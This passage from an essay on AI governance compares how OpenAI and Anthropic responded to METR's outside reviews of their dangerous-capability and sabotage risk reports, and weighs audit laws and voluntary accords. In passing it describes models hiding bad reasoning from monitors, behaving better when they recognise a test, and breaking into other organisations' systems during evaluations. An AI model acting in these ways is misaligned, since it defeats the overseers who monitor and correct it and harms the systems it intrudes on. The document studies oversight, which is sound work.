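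A holistic judgement has advantages, because no single test captures how dangerous a model is. But outsiders can't tell whether a company has moved a threshold they can't see. Anthropic's thresholds are public, so The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* could report that the company had rewritten two of them. The one for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic acknowledged that its models might give attackers significant help, but judged that they did not meet the new threshold. Publishing the thresholds didn't stop Anthropic from changing them, but it let outsiders see and debate the change.

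Readers also know less than METR does about how OpenAI handled the request. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, so OpenAI reviewed METR's account before publication. METR says its conclusions stayed the same, but OpenAI asked it to remove one passage. That passage compared the early draft of the research paper with the published version to discuss how OpenAI followed up on this recommendation.

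### Reasons for three refusals

OpenAI counts 11 recommendations that it did not act on. It published its reasons for not acting on three of them, all urgent. It gave METR private explanations for the METR recommendations it rejected.

One reviewer recommended that, in all the tests, OpenAI let the model attempt each task several times and keep the best answer. OpenAI said it had partly done this elsewhere and expected little gain from repeating everything. This is the weakest of the three reasons, since the exercise was meant to find the worst case and an attacker can try as often as they like. Another recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI answered that the test gave a unique warning signal and that dropping it would leave a major gap, which is a good reason. It added that broader changes to its criteria were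 out of scope for this release.

The reviewer's third recommendation was that OpenAI measure how much a user could achieve by combining a closed model with an open one, which might answer the dangerous questions the closed model refuses. OpenAI replied that the comparison would reveal little because its closed models already answered nearly all the harmless questions it used as stand-ins for dangerous ones. That is a fair point about the proposed test, but it doesn't answer how much the two models could achieve together on real dangerous tasks.

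METR considered all six of its urgent items at least partly addressed, so these three refusals presumably concerned advice from SecureBio or Kang. Each explanation is a sentence or two long and contains no obvious secret, so OpenAI could probably have published reasons for the other eight too.

### METR's three reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's risk reports offer the best comparison. In them, the company argues that its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe, for example by secretly sabotaging safety research. METR has reviewed three of these arguments and published how its criticisms changed as Anthropic revised the text.

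METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) contains the clearest case of a review changing a developer's mind. If training penalises written reasoning that looks bad, a model may learn to stop writing it down while behaving as before, and anyone monitoring the text will miss the problem. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the models. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic acknowledged that it had discovered internal miscommunication about this only because of METR's questions. A company has no obvious reason to volunteer a correction that weakens its own case, so this is good evidence that the review made a difference.

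An earlier draft of that review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed three and nine. Some of the final 12 were new, so Anthropic fixed more than 11 of the original 23.

The second review, of the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, went faster. METR sent Anthropic a draft on 25 February 2026 and received a revised report six days later. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists two significant and six minor issues that METR then removed. METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions and recommended that people read the earlier one, which shows what was wrong before Anthropic had METR's comments.

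The third dealt with the risk that Opus 4.6 could automate research. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, who judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so people who put the chance at 1 per cent and at 45 per cent gave the same answer. Five people initially gave other answers, and Anthropic asked them to clarify what they meant. It did not ask the people who answered "unlikely", some of whom might have ticked it by mistake.

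METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) recommends a larger survey with neutral wording and a "very unlikely" option. METR dropped two criticisms from this version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. One was that Anthropic had reported that none of the five participants thought the model met the threshold, although one had never directly answered the question. In March, METR had written that all five had changed their answers. It learned otherwise from additional information that Anthropic supplied for the later review.

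| Review by METR | Published | Recorded response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tests on gpt-oss | 2025 | 8 of 17 recommendations carried out |
| Anthropic on sabotage, Opus 4 and 4.1 | October 2025 | Open issues down from 23 to 12 |
| Anthropic on sabotage, Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 8 issues removed |
| Anthropic on automated research, Opus 4.6 | May 2026 | 2 issues removed in expectation of changes |

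These seem to be the only four reviews for which outsiders can compare a developer's response with the advice in any detail. METR carried out all four, which cover two companies, although Google and Meta also took part in the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Four cases with one reviewer are far too few to estimate how often developers take advice. The figures for Anthropic also aren't implementation rates, because METR can drop an issue when the company explains itself better or makes a more modest claim.

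### Corrected text and missing experiments

The eight issues that METR removed in March 2026 were mostly about how Anthropic had argued its case, and Anthropic could fix them by adding a missing step or stating a claim more precisely. Addressing the remaining criticisms would mostly have required new experiments. METR's main worry was that Opus 4.6 might recognise when it was being tested and behave better than usual. It had raised the same worry about Anthropic's assessment of the previous summer's models, and in both reviews it asked for better ways to establish what a model can't do. Similarly, by 2018 the EPA's chemical assessors had adopted most of the advice on finding studies but little of the advice on combining them.

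Anthropic later dropped one correction. Its 2025 report listed the assumption that no other major AI developer was using Claude on a large scale, perhaps with weaker safeguards than Anthropic's own. Anthropic left this out of the stated assumptions in its 2026 report. METR asked Anthropic to restore it, but it was still missing from the revised version.

Some of METR's advice concerned Anthropic's daily practice more than its report. Anthropic monitored about 10 per cent of the use of Claude Code, its programming tool, and METR recommended moving closer to 100 per cent. If a model misbehaves in five sessions and the company checks a random tenth of all sessions, it has a 41 per cent chance of checking at least one of the five. METR's review does not record whether Anthropic accepted this advice. A company can therefore appear responsive because it fixed the report that outsiders read, even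 if it never publicly answers the advice that would change its operations.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion in all three cases, but for the third report, METR (2026) said it would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. It was persuaded by its own tests and by the lack of public reports that the model had automated an important field of research since its release. The second review also relied partly on several weeks of public use without a major incident. That evidence was useful for judging the risk in spring, but it didn't exist when Anthropic decided to release the model in February.

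### Laws, bills and the White House Accord

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) goes furthest in asking for outside evaluation. Signing it is optional, but doing so gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Signatories agree to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. Signatories report to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries when this helps reduce the risks. They don't have to respond to each of an evaluator's recommendations.

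New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, but it doesn't require them to hire an outside auditor or reply to one.

Two California bills from 2025 took other approaches. SB 813 originally offered developers some protection from lawsuits if a state-approved private body certified them. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. Neither bill would have required developers to get audited, but a register could make it easier to exclude auditors who do bad work.

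The White House Accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored its assessors would break no law. An earlier voluntary promise had mixed results. In July 2023 many AI companies pledged at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) examined seven leading developers and found that none fully protected independent researchers who looked for and reported flaws. Several companies' terms of use let them ban people for testing a model's safety.

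None of these measures gives an evaluator what the US nuclear safety board has, a legal right to a reasoned answer to each recommendation.

### What carries over from government

The easiest practice for AI companies to copy would be replying in writing to each recommendation. METR and OpenAI came close to this with gpt-oss. Most usefully, both recorded what had happened. OpenAI marked the threshold request as implemented, METR marked it as partly met, and readers could see why they differed. A shared list, published by developers and evaluators with both verdicts, would make such disagreements visible every time. The record of US agencies suggests that the list would lead companies to explain their decisions more often than change their minds, but AI companies explain so little now that this would still be an improvement.

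Developers shouldn't write the charge alone. OpenAI set the limits on METR's advice, then refused another reviewer's advice, partly citing the scope of the release. DHS similarly complained that its reviewers had strayed beyond their six assigned points. The National Academies negotiate the charge with the sponsor before a study begins, and an evaluator could do the same with the developer. A charge might have two parts, one for advice the developer can follow before the launch and another for advice on the next model. The 14-day limit would apply only to the pre-launch advice.

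The way auditors were paid in the Gujarat experiment is harder to copy. A central pool paid them, and the researchers assigned them at random. OpenAI offers to pay all its evaluators, though some decline, and never makes payment depend on the result. This removes the most direct financial pressure, but evaluators may still hope to be hired again. A common fund paid for by all the large developers would reduce that incentive. It would do less about evaluators' reliance on developers for access, which METR needs even though it takes no payment. Random assignment would work badly for now because the Frontier Model Forum reports that few organisations can do this work.

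Repeat review is the agency practice that transfers best to AI evaluation. Developers release new models every few months, so METR could check Anthropic's reasoning three times in less than a year, while the EPA's reviewers waited three or four years between visits. The later reviews revealed the miscounted survey answer and the missing assumption. They would be even more useful if each began with a list of earlier recommendations and what happened to each one.

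Outside review is weakest when a company refuses a recommendation, because refusal has few consequences. OpenAI could release gpt-oss whatever the reviewers thought of its thresholds. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports, but The Next Web reports that it has not done so. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's policy commits it only to "work towards a practice of" seeking public outside review. Politicians have had limited success in getting answers. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, the US congressman Greg Casar demanded information. Casar's office (2026) later sent a second letter listing questions that the company had not fully answered, including whether the three incidents it had disclosed were the only ones.

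### How companies differ from agencies

Companies can act much faster than agencies. Anthropic revised a risk report in six days, whereas the EPA took eleven years to turn advice into a finished handbook. This is partly because Anthropic was editing an argument about one model, while the EPA was changing how dozens of scientists worked. But company leaders who want to follow advice also face fewer obstacles than an agency head, because they can change a test without a public comment period or the approval of other departments.

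Short timelines also limit what a review can achieve. A National Academies panel can spend a year deciding whether a method is sound, but an evaluator with a few weeks will tend to recommend what the developer can do in that time. By the time a deeper study is ready, the developer may have replaced the model. Advice on methods that a company uses for every model, such as its danger thresholds or its monitoring, should stay relevant longer than advice on a single launch.

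Competition gives AI companies more reason to reject evaluators' recommendations. Suppose two companies have equally risky models and a better test would delay each by three months. If only one waits, it loses customers, and the public is still exposed to the other's model. A government agency can spend three more months evaluating a chemical without losing the work to a rival agency. This is an argument for applying the same rule to all AI developers, because a company that follows costly advice on its own may improve safety very little.

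Trade secrets make public replies less complete, but a developer can still publish most of its case and let an evaluator vouch for the rest. Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, for example, contained five redactions. METR saw the full text and found that disclosing the redacted parts would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risks. This arrangement only works if the evaluator can object freely. In March, Anthropic could still veto METR's whole review, a power it gave up in the October agreement on embedded assessors.

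Finally, no legislature sets an AI company's budget. Congress could withhold construction money from Homeland Security until a panel had examined the department's risk assessment, but it has no similar power over a company funded by investors and customers. To compel the company, Congress would need to pass a law, which the company could lobby against or challenge in court.

### The case against mandatory audits

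The practical objection to compulsory audits is that there are too few auditors. The Frontier Model Forum describes the field as young and points out that it has no technical standards for testing the most advanced models, so two auditors may reach results that can't be compared. If every developer suddenly needed an audit before each release, the few good evaluators would have less time for each model, and new firms might offer quick approval. The Forum represents companies that an audit law would bind, but METR's experience supports the objection, since its third review of Anthropic took about two months and covered only one section of one report.

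Gujarat's audits were mandatory too, and they were mostly worthless before the reform. A bad mandatory audit can be worse than no audit if the public trusts the certificate.

A law might also lock in today's methods. Evaluators are still learning how to tell whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, and a statute that listed approved tests in 2026 could make companies run obsolete ones in 2029. Legal requirements could also make companies less open. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions about Opus 4.6 and corrected its account of how it had trained earlier models after METR asked for details. A company whose licence depended on the outcome of an evaluation might have its lawyers handle such questions.

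These objections are stronger against an audit that a model must pass than against a requirement that developers undergo an evaluation and respond to it. If a law only required developers to publish an evaluator's recommendations with their own replies, the evaluator wouldn't decide whether the company could launch, and the company would have less reason to look for a lenient one. The law wouldn't need to prescribe any particular test, but it would need some rule about who chooses the evaluators and what questions they are asked, or a developer could comply by asking a friendly firm an easy question.

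Stanford HAI recommends another measure that needs no official auditors, a "safe harbour" that would stop companies from banning or suing researchers who test their models in good faith. That would bring in many more people than the handful of organisations with contracts, and they could publish without a developer's approval. But they would see only what customers see, so they could expose a model that gives dangerous answers and still have no way to uncover the miscounted survey answer at Anthropic or the thresholds that OpenAI keeps private.
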